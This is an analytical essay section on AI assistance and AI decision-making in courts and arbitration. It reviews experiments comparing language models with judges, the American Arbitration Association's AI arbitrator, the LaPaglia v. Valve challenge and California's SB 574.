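A risk score gives a judge a single number, whereas a draft decision contains an outcome, the reasons for it and the wording. Even a number without reasons can anchor judges, moving their decisions toward it. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) recounts an experiment in which rigged dice shifted sentencing decisions on identical facts, and Thomson Reuters cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges that also found anchoring. The judges in these experiments had no reason to trust the number, so an anchor with plausible reasons could have a stronger effect.

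Rejecting a draft also takes more work than rejecting a recommendation. A bail judge can simply make the other order, but a judge who rejects a draft has to write a new one or ask for one. But a draft gives a careful reader more to check. The sentence about the carpet in the deposit claim can be compared with the inventory, while a score of 4 contains no statements to dispute. The modest effects of scores are therefore weak evidence that drafts will have modest effects.

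Two experiments from 2026 come closer to answering the question. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Los Angeles trial court on cases in which a company sues over a debt it has bought and the debtor never responds. Court staff have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages. The researchers built an assistant that marks whether each requirement is satisfied and links to the passages that support its answer.

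Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. They had the assistant's recommendations for half of the reviews. With the assistant, accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher, and the time spent on each requirement fell by about 13 seconds, or a quarter. The largest gains came where students had to search through pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment, which they judged correctly 88% of the time with help and 78% without.

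The gains were less certain for serious defects because there were few of them. Eleven of the 204 reviews in each group involved a case that the court should have rejected outright. Unaided students caught eight of these and aided students caught nine. The assistant helped more with claims for too much money, where aided students caught 17 of 18 and unaided students caught 11.

Worledge and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that roughly 100 of the assistant's 1,428 recommendations were wrong, although the researchers had planted no errors. Students caught most of these errors but accepted some on points that unaided students got right. The linked passages probably helped, since a student could check a date in seconds. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students, in which Nielsen and others found that AI highlighting cut the time needed to review legal complaints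 by 30% without measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. That finding supports Quebec's choice to let judges use AI to locate information but not to interpret the facts.

The other experiment, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, a chatbot that draws on Pakistani rulings and statutes, and six lectures on using it in court. The second received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and the third received only the general course. Judges in the first group sent about 212 more messages than those in the third, while judges in the second sent only 25 more. The lectures on JudgeGPT also shifted judges' use away from open legal questions, where answers are hard to verify, and towards improving their own text.

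In a district where about a fifth of judges had the chatbot and the targeted training, courts closed an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%, and appeals per case fell slightly. An estimate this large is hard to believe. If the whole gain came from that fifth, each of them closed about 31% more cases, or roughly 36 extra a month on the average workload judges reported, yet they sent the chatbot only about 22 messages a month.

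Mehmood and colleagues also had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. The model picked the later opinion 59% of the time in the targeted group and 42% in the group without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers matched its choice in 71% of comparisons, about as often as they agreed with each other. Neither this comparison nor the appeal rate tests directly for invented findings of fact, which can still read well.

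Neither experiment shows what judges do with a wrong draft. The students saw wrong recommendations but were not judges, and the Pakistani trial has no reported test with deliberate errors. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given sitting judges faulty drafts and counted how many they signed.

### What a signature shows

Courts that use AI often point out that a judge signs every decision. Research on risk scores supports part of this defence, because it shows that judges do reject the recommendations they are given, in some courts more often than they accept them.

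Judges are free to reject advice, but they do not necessarily use that freedom well. When a judge overrides a release recommendation for a Black defendant and follows it for a white one, both are human decisions, and the signatures do not reveal the unequal treatment. Judges can also sign without much review when no AI is involved. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment in Los Angeles, Worledge and colleagues found six that the court should have rejected, and the court had granted all six.

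A judge's signature is also supposed to make one person answerable. If Albright is right, a recommendation weakens that, because a judge who follows it can shift blame to it. In Loomis, the court tried to protect the judge's role by requiring reasons for the sentence that were independent of the score. That works for a score, which supplies no reasons, but a drafting tool can supply those reasons along with the result. A judge could then formally meet the requirement with factors that the software chose.

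Courts could use Dane County's method to measure how much drafts influence judges. A court would have its software prepare a draft in every case but show it to the judge only in even-numbered cases, keeping the other drafts sealed until after judgment. The odd-numbered cases would show how often judges reach the draft's result unaided, and any higher rate of agreement in the even-numbered cases would be the draft's effect. The court would have to compare decisions case by case, because in Dane County the changes did not show up in the totals.

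## Experiments that put language models in the judge's place

Researchers have also had language models decide whole cases themselves instead of advising a human judge. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran at the University of Chicago Law School ran the two best-known experiments. In each, they gave an OpenAI model a case that other researchers had already put to American federal judges, and compared the rulings. The models followed the law more closely than the judges did, and lawyers disagree about whether this would make them better or worse judges.

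### A war-crimes appeal

The first case was a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, had adapted it for an experiment with 32 federal judges (later papers count 31), who each spent 55 minutes on it. The briefs were invented and focused on one legal issue.

The researchers wrote four versions of the case in a 2 x 2 factorial design. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and an earlier ruling either supported the lower court's decision or counted against it. Each judge saw only one version, so a large difference between the groups would suggest what had influenced the judges.

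Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld the lower court's decision 45 percentage points more often for one defendant than for the other. With about 16 judges for each defendant, that is a difference of roughly seven judges. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character.

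Law students did the opposite. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) compares 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools and finds that the precedent influenced the students but sympathy did not. The judges' indifference to precedent does not seem peculiar to one small group of Americans, since *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) also reports no effect of precedent among 299 judges from seven countries.

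Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The precedent strongly affected its rulings but the defendant's character did not, so it resembled the students rather than the judges. Posner and Saran then tried to make it rule more like a judge. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, they describe asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it explicitly to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

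The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4o deferred to precedent more than the judges did. This supports Posner and Saran's conclusion that GPT-4o followed the law "more accurately" than the judges only if the precedent deserved to be followed, and Spamann and Klöhn describe it as weak. A judge may reasonably give a weak precedent little weight, and a model strongly swayed by one may be overvaluing it.

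Posner and Saran had the chatbot Claude write their article on the experiment, then edited it lightly. The draft suggested that AI could be valuable in cases where strict application of rules is desirable. They added a sentence in brackets saying they doubt there are many such cases. This addition reverses the practical advice, and a reviewer who checked only for factual errors would have had no reason to make it.

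### A car accident, a rule and a standard

The second experiment tests whether models follow the law more closely under a rule than under a standard. A rule attaches a fixed result to a fact that anyone can check. A standard states the law's aim and leaves the judge to decide what it requires. In the deposit claim, a rule might bar the landlord from deducting anything without an inventory signed by both sides. If a signature were missing, the tenant would win. A standard might let the landlord deduct a "reasonable" amount for damage, and the judge would have to consider the age of the carpet, the size of the stain and how the tenant had treated the flat.

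*Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2024) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide an invented car accident case. The accident was connected to Kansas and Nebraska, one of which limited the damages a victim could receive, and the judges had to decide which state's law applied. For the experiment, half of them sat in Wyoming, which uses the law of the place where the accident happened. The others sat in South Dakota, which uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, usually the parties' home state if they share one.

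| Court | Test | Accident in Kansas, parties from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, parties from Kansas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Rule: place of the accident | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota | Standard: most significant relationship | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

The researchers also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic party, which made eight versions of the case. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did. Sympathy had no measurable effect this time. In an early draft, Klerman and Spamann (2021) report that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require the limit. In a later summary, Spamann and Klerman (2023) add that judges who should have applied the South Dakota standard tended to choose the law of the place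 of the accident.

Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome in 100% of its rulings, compared with 52% for the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made no errors either, although some other models did. Both models had perfect scores in both courts, whether they had a rule or a standard to apply.

This study counts a ruling as "correct" if it names the state in the table above and as an error otherwise. Posner and Saran took this definition from the original experiment and acknowledge its weakness. In Wyoming the law leaves little to argue about, but a judge in South Dakota who names the other state may have misunderstood the standard or may have used the discretion it gives her, and the study counts both as errors. The judges followed the law somewhat more often in Wyoming, but the difference was not statistically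 significant.

The 52% score is also hard to interpret, because several habits would produce a score of about 50%. A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. So would a judge who always chose the state with no limit on damages, because that state's law is correct in half of the versions, or one who always chose the place of the accident, which is correct in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota. Klerman and Spamann found signs that judges favoured both full compensation and the place of the accident, so many of them were probably not guessing.

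GPT-5's score is limited evidence because it comes from many runs on eight versions of one accident. The repeated runs show that the model is consistent, but they add no new cases. GPT-5's training data may also have included discussions of the experiment, because a draft had been public since January 2021.

### From a correct answer to a fit judge

Courts should be careful about drawing conclusions from either experiment, because the researchers had already done much of a judge's work. They selected the documents, settled the facts and reduced the dispute to one legal question. No witness testified, and neither side hid anything. If the researchers had prepared the deposit claim like this, the file would have stated that the tenant never signed the inventory and that the mark by the window was there when she moved in. The case would then have been fairly easy to decide, because the hard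 part was finding her message in the attachments and deciding whether to believe it.

The case also needs one correct answer so that researchers can calculate a score. Many real disputes have one, but judges spend much of their time on those that do not. A study limited to questions with known answers will favour whoever is best at those questions.

The comparison was also unfair to the judges in some ways. A federal judge normally has law clerks to research which state's law applies and opposing lawyers to point out mistakes, and an appeals court can correct the decision. In the experiment, the judges had 50 minutes, and no litigant's money depended on their answers. A fairer test would compare the model with a judge and their staff.

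The result still matters, because working out which state's law applies is a real legal task, and the answer can determine how much an injured person receives. If judges perform anywhere near as badly in court as they did in the experiment, it would be worth having a model answer the same question after the judge has decided it, and having the judge reconsider if the two answers differ. The evidence supports this much smaller role better than it supports having a model decide the case.

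### Judicial error or good judgment

The simplest interpretation of these experiments is that judges make mistakes that good models avoid. A convicted man's appeal should not depend on whether the judge likes him. If it does, two defendants with the same legal argument will get different results without learning why. The judges in the war-crimes experiment gave only legal and policy reasons, so a defendant who lost because he was unsympathetic would not have seen that reason in the judgment and could not have challenged it on appeal.

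Posner and Saran prefer another interpretation, that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength" (quoted in Norton and Rapoport, 2025). Judges can depart from a rule when following it would have a bad moral, social or policy result. Suppose the tenant had refused to sign the inventory because she planned to blame any damage on the previous tenant, and then burned a hole in the carpet. A formalist, who applies the legal rule as written whatever the result, would order the landlord to return her whole deposit. Many judges would look for a way to avoid that, and most people would probably want them to.

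Posner's best-known argument for this interpretation is the similarity between GPT-4o and the students. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people would not, but this may be because students have never run a trial or assessed a witness. They could still be right about the precedent. There is also contrary evidence about the effect of experience. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, cite an experiment by Dan Kahan and others in which lawyers were less prone than students to reason towards the result they wanted.

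The judges' departures from the law in these two experiments do not look very wise. In the war-crimes appeal, they responded to personal characteristics that had no bearing on the legal issue. In the accident case, many awarded full compensation despite a legal limit. Some may have thought the limit unjust, but a trial judge normally has no power to set aside a valid limit for that reason. A useful test is whether the judge would be willing to write down the real reason. An appeal court can accept or reject a written reason, such as that the signature rule should not protect a tenant who refused to sign in bad faith, but it cannot review a preference for likeable defendants that was left out of the judgment.

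Language models have a similar problem with hidden reasons. Posner said in his lecture that it is unclear whether the reasons a model gives are what led to its decision. He also suggested that the models are formalist because they learn from the "official story" of law. Published opinions present the result as following from the law, whatever else may have influenced the judge, so a model trained on them learns to decide as judges claim to decide. This seems plausible, and it would also explain why telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy had so little effect, since judges rarely write that sympathy decided a case.

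Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to AI judges even if they can accurately predict what a good human judge would decide. He argues that the prediction would still come from correlations, such as those between outcomes and patterns of syntax in legal texts. As with the program that predicted human rights rulings from textual patterns, a losing tenant would not learn what was wrong with her case.

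In the introduction to *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran suggest that resolving this disagreement may depend less on progress in AI than on old questions about what judges are for. Posner's reason for wanting a human to decide very close cases is unrelated to accuracy: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### How easily a model changes its ruling

The models' perfect consistency in the accident case does not show that they are stable in general, because a model can give the same answer every time it is given the same file and still change its answer after a lawyer rewrites the brief.

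In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) study how much a ruling depends on the quality of the advocates. They use 15 appeal cases in which at least one judge dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Because competent judges disagreed, neither answer counts as wrong. Several language models, some more convincing than others, write arguments for each side, and other models decide the cases.

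The comparison keeps the case the same and changes the advocate. In an invented example, a model rules for the tenant in 80% of runs when the better advocate represents her, and in 50% when the better advocate represents the landlord. The law and facts are the same, so the difference of 30 percentage points comes from advocacy. A difference of zero would not be ideal either. Suttle and Lillis point out that a fair hearing requires a judge who can be persuaded, and a model that never changed its ruling might be ignoring the arguments.

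They also expect persuadability to vary between countries. Models seem to know American law better than Irish law because they have seen more of it, so they may depend more on the advocates in an Irish case. If so, a small country would have more reason to worry about unequal representation before an AI judge. Earlier research that they cite found that larger models and models that reason in steps before answering were harder to persuade. That research mostly covered moral, political and factual questions, usually with only one side arguing. Coan and Surden (2025) found that models' answers to constitutional questions were highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt and to counterarguments.

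A persuadable model is riskier than an equally persuadable judge, because a lawyer with access to the same model could test 500 versions of a brief in an afternoon and file the one that works, which she could not do with a judge. A tenant without a lawyer probably would not know how to do this. Courts could keep their model private or change it often, but then the parties would know less about who or what was deciding their case.

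Irrelevant text can also change a model's answer. In a study described by Harvard Law School, Carissa Chen, a doctoral student in economics, asked 16 commercial models 100 questions about the meaning of legal texts, using more than 800,000 queries. Telling a model that red is the best colour in the world affected its answer to whether a tomato is a vegetable. Answers to the same question could also change within a few months. A higher court that repeated the question on appeal might therefore get a different answer, so a court using such a tool would at least have to keep the exact version it had used.

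Oddly, GPT-4o could ignore a sympathetic defendant, while other models could not ignore a remark about the colour red. One possible explanation is that judges' opinions often dismiss sympathy as irrelevant, which gives a model many examples to learn from, whereas no opinion explains why a favourite colour is irrelevant to a question about tomatoes. Chen's questions were also much shorter than a case file, which gives a stray sentence more weight. Irrelevant factors can influence human judges too. Wills notes research showing that the order in which judges see the evidence can affect how they assess criminal cases.

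Chen also suggests that courts could use this variation to separate easy questions from difficult ones, and give the difficult ones to a judge. If many models agree on a question regardless of its wording, the answer may be clear.

### Differences between models and between people

Some of the largest differences are between models. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models gave 158,388 answers on whether a party should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes along and the party can fully compensate the other side. In the baseline version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of its answers.

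These answers were advice to a party, not rulings, and neither position is legally wrong. Some lawyers think a contract lets each party choose between performing and paying damages, while others think people should keep their promises. But judges sometimes have to choose between such views, and a court that used one model would apply the same view in every case. If every court used the same model, the tenant's result would depend on which product the court administration had bought.

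People's answers also vary much more than one model's answers do. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares human and model answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable, a word that appears in many legal standards. Overall, the models tracked human judgments fairly well. Their answers were systematically higher or lower than people's on 19 of the questions, but the shift was extreme on only four, meaning that a randomly chosen model answer would be above a randomly chosen human answer at least 80% of the time, or below it at least 80% of the time.

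The models' answers varied much less than people's, though. If 100 people had to say how much a landlord could reasonably deduct for the carpet, they might choose anything from nothing to €600, while a model's answer might be €300 nearly every time. That may be close to the average person's view, but it hides how much people disagree. When several appeal judges hear a case together, the court benefits from this disagreement because a judge who sees the case differently can write a dissent, but three copies of one model would rarely disagree enough to produce one.

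### An exam that the models failed

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) report a much worse result for AI than Posner and Saran do. They had models take the 2025 entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The human candidates were competing for 13 positions and needed at least five years of relevant experience. The exam has 50 single-choice questions on the law and a practice case in which candidates have two hours to write a judgment, and it is followed by an interview.

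The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model. In some of the tests they could retrieve legislation and earlier rulings from a database. They scored satisfactorily on the questions, but none passed the written judgment. The problems included invented content, incorrect citations of legal provisions and weak logical argument. Karp and colleagues mention that models similarly passed the multiple-choice part of Brazil's bar exam but did badly at drafting a legal document.

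All three models are more than a year old and predate GPT-5, so their failure is not good evidence that current models would fail. Their age also helps explain why the Chicago results look so different, as does the difference in tasks. Choosing between Kansas and Nebraska law is close to a single-choice question, even if the model also gives reasons. A written judgment has to identify the issues, deal with each argument and cite the right provisions, and one mistake can undermine the rest.

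The exam was also a stricter test because it was new and the official committee marked it. The models failed it, though they had done fairly well when the researchers practised on five earlier exams. Karp and colleagues had language models mark the answers too, and their marks often differed from the committee's. A court that tested a drafting tool on old cases and had another model mark the results could therefore overestimate the tool.

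### Newer tests

Arbel and Hoffman tested more difficult legal judgment against a known answer. Judges sometimes have to decide what the parties to a contract would have agreed on an issue it does not cover. Arbel and Hoffman took real contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest. Laypeople were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time, and the models 88% of the time. Different models, with different prompts, kept giving the same answer.

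That agreement is compatible with the Vanderbilt experiment because the tasks differ. The rest of a contract contains evidence about the hidden term, so models that read it well should agree. It contains much less evidence about whether breaking a promise for profit is acceptable, so answers to that question reflect the models' own tendencies.

The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when it was unusual. Even then, they did better than every human group. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and a third from the wording of the contract. That puts a party at a disadvantage when its whole case is that the deal was unusual. Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts treat the predictions as evidence that the parties can contest, which would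 give that party a chance to explain why the model is wrong.

The newest test, *JusticeAxis* (2026), treats applying rules too rigidly and using discretion without a legal basis as opposite errors, and it scores each ruling against three references written by lawyers. This is better than counting every departure from a rule as a mistake. The models still fell short of the references, and they failed in different ways depending on their size. Adding a system that maps the elements of a case and draws on verified experience partly reduced the shortfall. The test covers only criminal cases, which its designers built from existing public recordings, footage and court records, so the models could not ask witnesses further questions.

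## The AI arbitrator for construction disputes

Since November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a leading provider of private dispute resolution, has offered an "AI arbitrator" that analyses a dispute and drafts the decision for a human to review and sign. In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private person decide their dispute instead of a judge. A court can enforce the decision, called an award, like a judgment. Mayer Brown (2025) describes the AI arbitrator as the first AI tool that a major arbitration body has used to generate awards.

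The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards. At launch it handled only construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator could decide from documents, without witnesses. It now takes commercial disputes too, but only claims for money.

### From filing to award

Suppose a roofer claims $15,000 that a shop owner is withholding because her new roof leaks. One of the exhibits is an email in which she chose a cheaper sealant against his advice. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the roofer files online and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The owner has ten business days to agree to the process. If she refuses, the roofer gets the $2,500 back. If their contract already requires arbitration through the association, the case continues under its ordinary rules.

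If the owner agrees, the roofer has ten business days to submit his evidence and arguments, she has ten to answer, and he has ten more to reply. Neither the software nor the human arbitrator may consider anything outside these submissions.

The software also selects the human arbitrator from the association's roster, and the rules set no criteria for its choice. Either side can object on grounds such as bias, in which case the association removes the arbitrator and the software picks another. Letting a system choose its own reviewer is odd. There is no sign that it favours lenient reviewers, but the association could remove the doubt by drawing names at random.

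The table combines the rules with the account in the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, its product page.

| Stage | What the software writes | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | A description of each exhibit and legal source | The party that filed it |
| Case summary | Each side's position, the key issues and a timeline | Both parties comment, and the arbitrator reads the comments |
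| Analysis | An assessment of each key issue | The arbitrator |
| Draft award | The result, the sum and brief reasons | The arbitrator |

Letting the parties comment on the summary is a better safeguard than Christopher McNall's private check of his summaries in the British tax case. The roofer knows that the sealant email matters, so he will quickly notice if the summary leaves it out. Human judges overlook evidence too. In Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, Bridget McCormack, who led the association when it launched the tool, recalls dealing with complaints about this as chief justice of Michigan.

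The parties don't see the analysis or the draft award. If the summary includes the email but the analysis dismisses it as irrelevant, the roofer finds out only from the signed award. He can then request corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but not a different decision. Showing both sides the draft would be an easy way to catch such mistakes. Many California trial judges already publish tentative rulings so that lawyers can argue against them. The losing side would probably contest every paragraph, which would take time, but it would also be the most likely to find a real error.

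### Whether the human decides

The American Arbitration Association insists that a human arbitrator always decides, but its rules have the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", and its launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), refers to the tool's "decision-making".

A system that proposes who wins and how much they get is deciding the case, with a human in the loop, unless the arbitrator works through the case independently. The arbitrator reads the software's analysis before choosing a result, whereas in Shenzhen the judge chooses the result before the software writes the reasons. Omer Er, a lawyer quoted in Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, expects the arbitrator's task to shift from deciding afresh to assessing the system's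 reasoning. He also warns that a system trained on past awards may suppress arguments that those awards did not contain.

The arbitrator has one good opportunity to decide the case himself, when he gives feedback on the key issues. He might write that the owner chose the sealant and must pay for the leak, in which case the software only drafts the award on that basis. But if he accepts the software's analysis unchanged, without opening the exhibits, the software has decided the case.

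The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* for July 2026 report fixes for two faults. One sometimes let arbitrators skip this stage by moving on to the sums before completing the required feedback, and the other let the software base the award on an unfinished analysis. Other faults remain open, including one that can make a page of case highlights wrongly indicate that the claimant submitted no position statement. The notes mention no award that went wrong as a result, but an arbitrator who relied on that page without opening the file might miss the statement.

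According to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, the association had published no firm guidance on how thoroughly the human must review the submissions and the draft. The fee may limit that review. If $1,500 of the $2,500 fee went to an arbitrator who charges $400 an hour (the $1,500 and $400 are invented figures), it would pay for less than four hours of work, including reading the file.

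Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators* predicts that parties will want to know how often the human confirms or overturns the AI's decision. The association does not appear to have published that figure, or even the number of cases. As in Brazil, a low rate of changes could mean that the drafts are good or that the reviewers are careless. A better test, as with the Shenzhen system, would be to have other arbitrators decide a sample of closed cases again without the AI's analysis. This would be unusually easy because each case is entirely on paper. The association would also need to give some files to two arbitrators working without the AI, to find out how much humans disagree with each other.

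### The claimed savings

The American Arbitration Association advertises cost savings of 35% to 45% and cases that finish 20% to 25% sooner. These figures probably do not come from real cases, because its leaflet from October 2025, before the launch, already gave the same time saving and a cost saving of at least 35% (American Arbitration Association, 2025). National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) attributes the figures to early testing.

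*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports a larger estimate from the association, a reduction of 40% to 50%, from 60–75 days to 30–45. This is hard to reconcile with the rules. If both sides use all the time allowed, the response, the two submissions and the reply take 40 business days, or about 56 calendar days, before anybody comments on the summary. The case can finish sooner if the parties file early, since later deadlines now move up when a stage ends. But most of the time in such a case is allotted to the parties, so faster drafting has a limited effect on its length.

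### What the parties agree to

An arbitrator's power comes from a contract, while a court's comes from the state, and a defendant cannot opt out of it. The parties to an arbitration can choose an engineer instead of a lawyer, or do without a hearing, which raises the question of whether they can also choose a machine. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 basically tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements and awards according to their terms. She still thinks it questionable whether a court would enforce an award that no human had signed, so the human arbitrator's signature also protects the award's legal force.

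The roofer and the owner give unusually strong consent because they know about the AI and either can refuse it after the dispute has begun. None of the court users in the earlier cases had that choice. But until the July update, the filing form weakened this consent by selecting a binding award by default, even though the rules let the parties choose an advisory one.

Consent will mean less if the tool spreads to other disputes. Horton (2024) argues in *Forced Robot Arbitration* that AI adjudication is most likely to flourish in forced arbitration, where a company's standard contract requires customers or workers to arbitrate. The AAA told Bloomberg that it expects to expand into consumer and employment cases. If the tenant in the deposit claim had signed a lease with an AI arbitration clause, she might never have noticed the clause. Under the present rules, she could still refuse the AI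 process when the landlord filed. But the AAA writes the rules, and the version in force on the day of filing applies, so the AAA could remove this protection after she signed the lease.

### How little a court can review

The Federal Arbitration Act lets a court set aside an award if the arbitrator exceeded his powers, committed misconduct or was biased. Courts generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning. Horton doubts that a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to set aside an award.

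A court can uphold an arbitration award even when it contains a serious factual mistake. Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Arbitrator Award Containing Clear Factual Error* describes a dispute in which the parties had agreed to bear their own legal fees for some settled counterclaims. The arbitrator awarded fees without separating out the work on those counterclaims. The appeal court accepted that the mistake had decided the issue, but it upheld the award because the fact was not obvious enough to meet the second part of its test. If Judge Wingate's restraining order had been an arbitration award, the invented colleges might not have been enough to overturn it.

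The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* states that the human arbitrator remains responsible for the award. It is unclear what that responsibility means for a party who loses because of an error, since the rules exclude all liability for the association and the arbitrator, and neither has to testify about the case. Such immunity is traditional in arbitration and protects arbitrators from losing parties who want revenge, but it was easier to justify when arbitrators wrote the awards themselves.

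### LaPaglia v. Valve

John LaPaglia, a customer of the computer games shop Steam, lost an arbitration against its owner, Valve, in January 2025. He asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, arguing that the arbitrator, Michael Saydah, had let AI do his job. The AAA administered the case, but it was an ordinary arbitration that ended ten months before the AI arbitrator existed, and the parties had not agreed to any use of AI.

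The evidence that Saydah had used AI for the award was circumstantial. According to Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* (2025), LaPaglia alleged that Saydah had said he used AI to write articles and wanted to decide quickly because of a trip to the Galápagos. Reynolds's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports that the 29-page award came 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays. The award also contained statements that neither side had presented, such as one about horror elements on the games platform Roblox. A law clerk asked ChatGPT about the paragraph containing that statement, and it answered that AI had probably written it.

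ChatGPT's opinion has almost no value as evidence, because chatbots cannot reliably recognise AI-generated text. A more interesting passage in the award stated that Sony and Microsoft had formed a cloud gaming partnership "just last year". The two companies announced one in 2019, so the statement was about five years out of date. A language model trained on old articles could have produced it, but so could a person who copied from an old article.

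LaPaglia's legal argument was stronger than his evidence. His contract promised "a neutral arbitrator" who would give written reasons, and courts have overturned awards when someone other than the appointed arbitrator took part in the decision, including one case in which an impostor sat on the panel. If Saydah did hand the decision to ChatGPT, that seems no more acceptable than handing it to a stranger.

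Valve replied that LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration had been sanctioned for AI-fabricated citations. It also said that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia case that did not contain it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) traces the quotation to a later annotation printed with the case, so the petition misattributed a real quotation.

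On 9 December 2025 Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the case because it involved too little money for a federal court, which can hear disputes of this kind only when more than $75,000 is at stake. She did not rule on the question of AI. Law360's *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) lists no later development.

Parties who choose the AI arbitrator give up most of LaPaglia's argument, since they have agreed to a preliminary decision by AI. But under the rules, a human will review and validate that decision, so a losing party could argue that an arbitrator who signed it unread had exceeded his powers. To prove this, the party would need the draft or a record of the review, and the association decides which case documents are too confidential to release.

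### California's ban on delegation

A California law of 30 September 2026 prohibits arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI (CalMatters, *SB 574*, 2026). It also prohibits them from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties. The law would have covered the Roblox paragraph if AI wrote it.

Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded from an earlier version of the bill that arbitrations based in California could not use the AAA's tool. By July the AAA was already refusing binding cases there. The phrase "any part" is broad, and a machine's first assessment of who is right seems to be part of a decision, although an arbitrator who rewrites the analysis of every issue could argue that he has delegated nothing. Horton told Bloomberg that a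 categorical state ban might conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, which generally overrides state rules that interfere with arbitration.

An earlier version of the bill would have required judges to disclose whether they or their staff had relied on generative AI in a ruling. The summary of the final version does not mention this requirement.

### Estonia's "robot judge"

No state court offers anything as close to an AI judge as the AAA's service, although many people believe that Estonia does. The belief comes from a 2019 *Wired* article, which reported that Estonia's justice ministry wanted a "robot judge" for small claims under €7,000. The ministry has denied developing one.

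Estonia has partly automated its payment order procedure. A creditor applies online for an order to pay an undisputed debt. If the debtor objects, the fast procedure ends, and a creditor who wants to continue has to take the dispute to a judge. The software therefore never has to decide who is right. But the procedure relies on a weaker kind of consent than the AI arbitrator does, because it treats silence as acceptance, and a debtor may stay silent because they misunderstood the letter.

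### Whether people accept such decisions as fair

In *Algorithms in the court*, Barysė and Sarel (2023) asked people how fair it would be to use algorithms in court for each of Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions, from acquiring information to implementing a decision. People considered algorithms fairer for acquiring information than for the other three, and legal professionals were more sceptical than others about automated implementation. The survey was exploratory and covered imagined uses, but if the pattern holds, people will accept a search tool more readily than the AI arbitrator, which analyses the evidence and proposes the decision.

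*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which people thought proceedings before a human judge were fairer than the same proceedings before an AI. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret. The AI arbitrator gives brief reasons and no hearing. The chance to correct the summary may partly replace a hearing, because it shows a party that the system has registered her argument, but the experiments did not test this.

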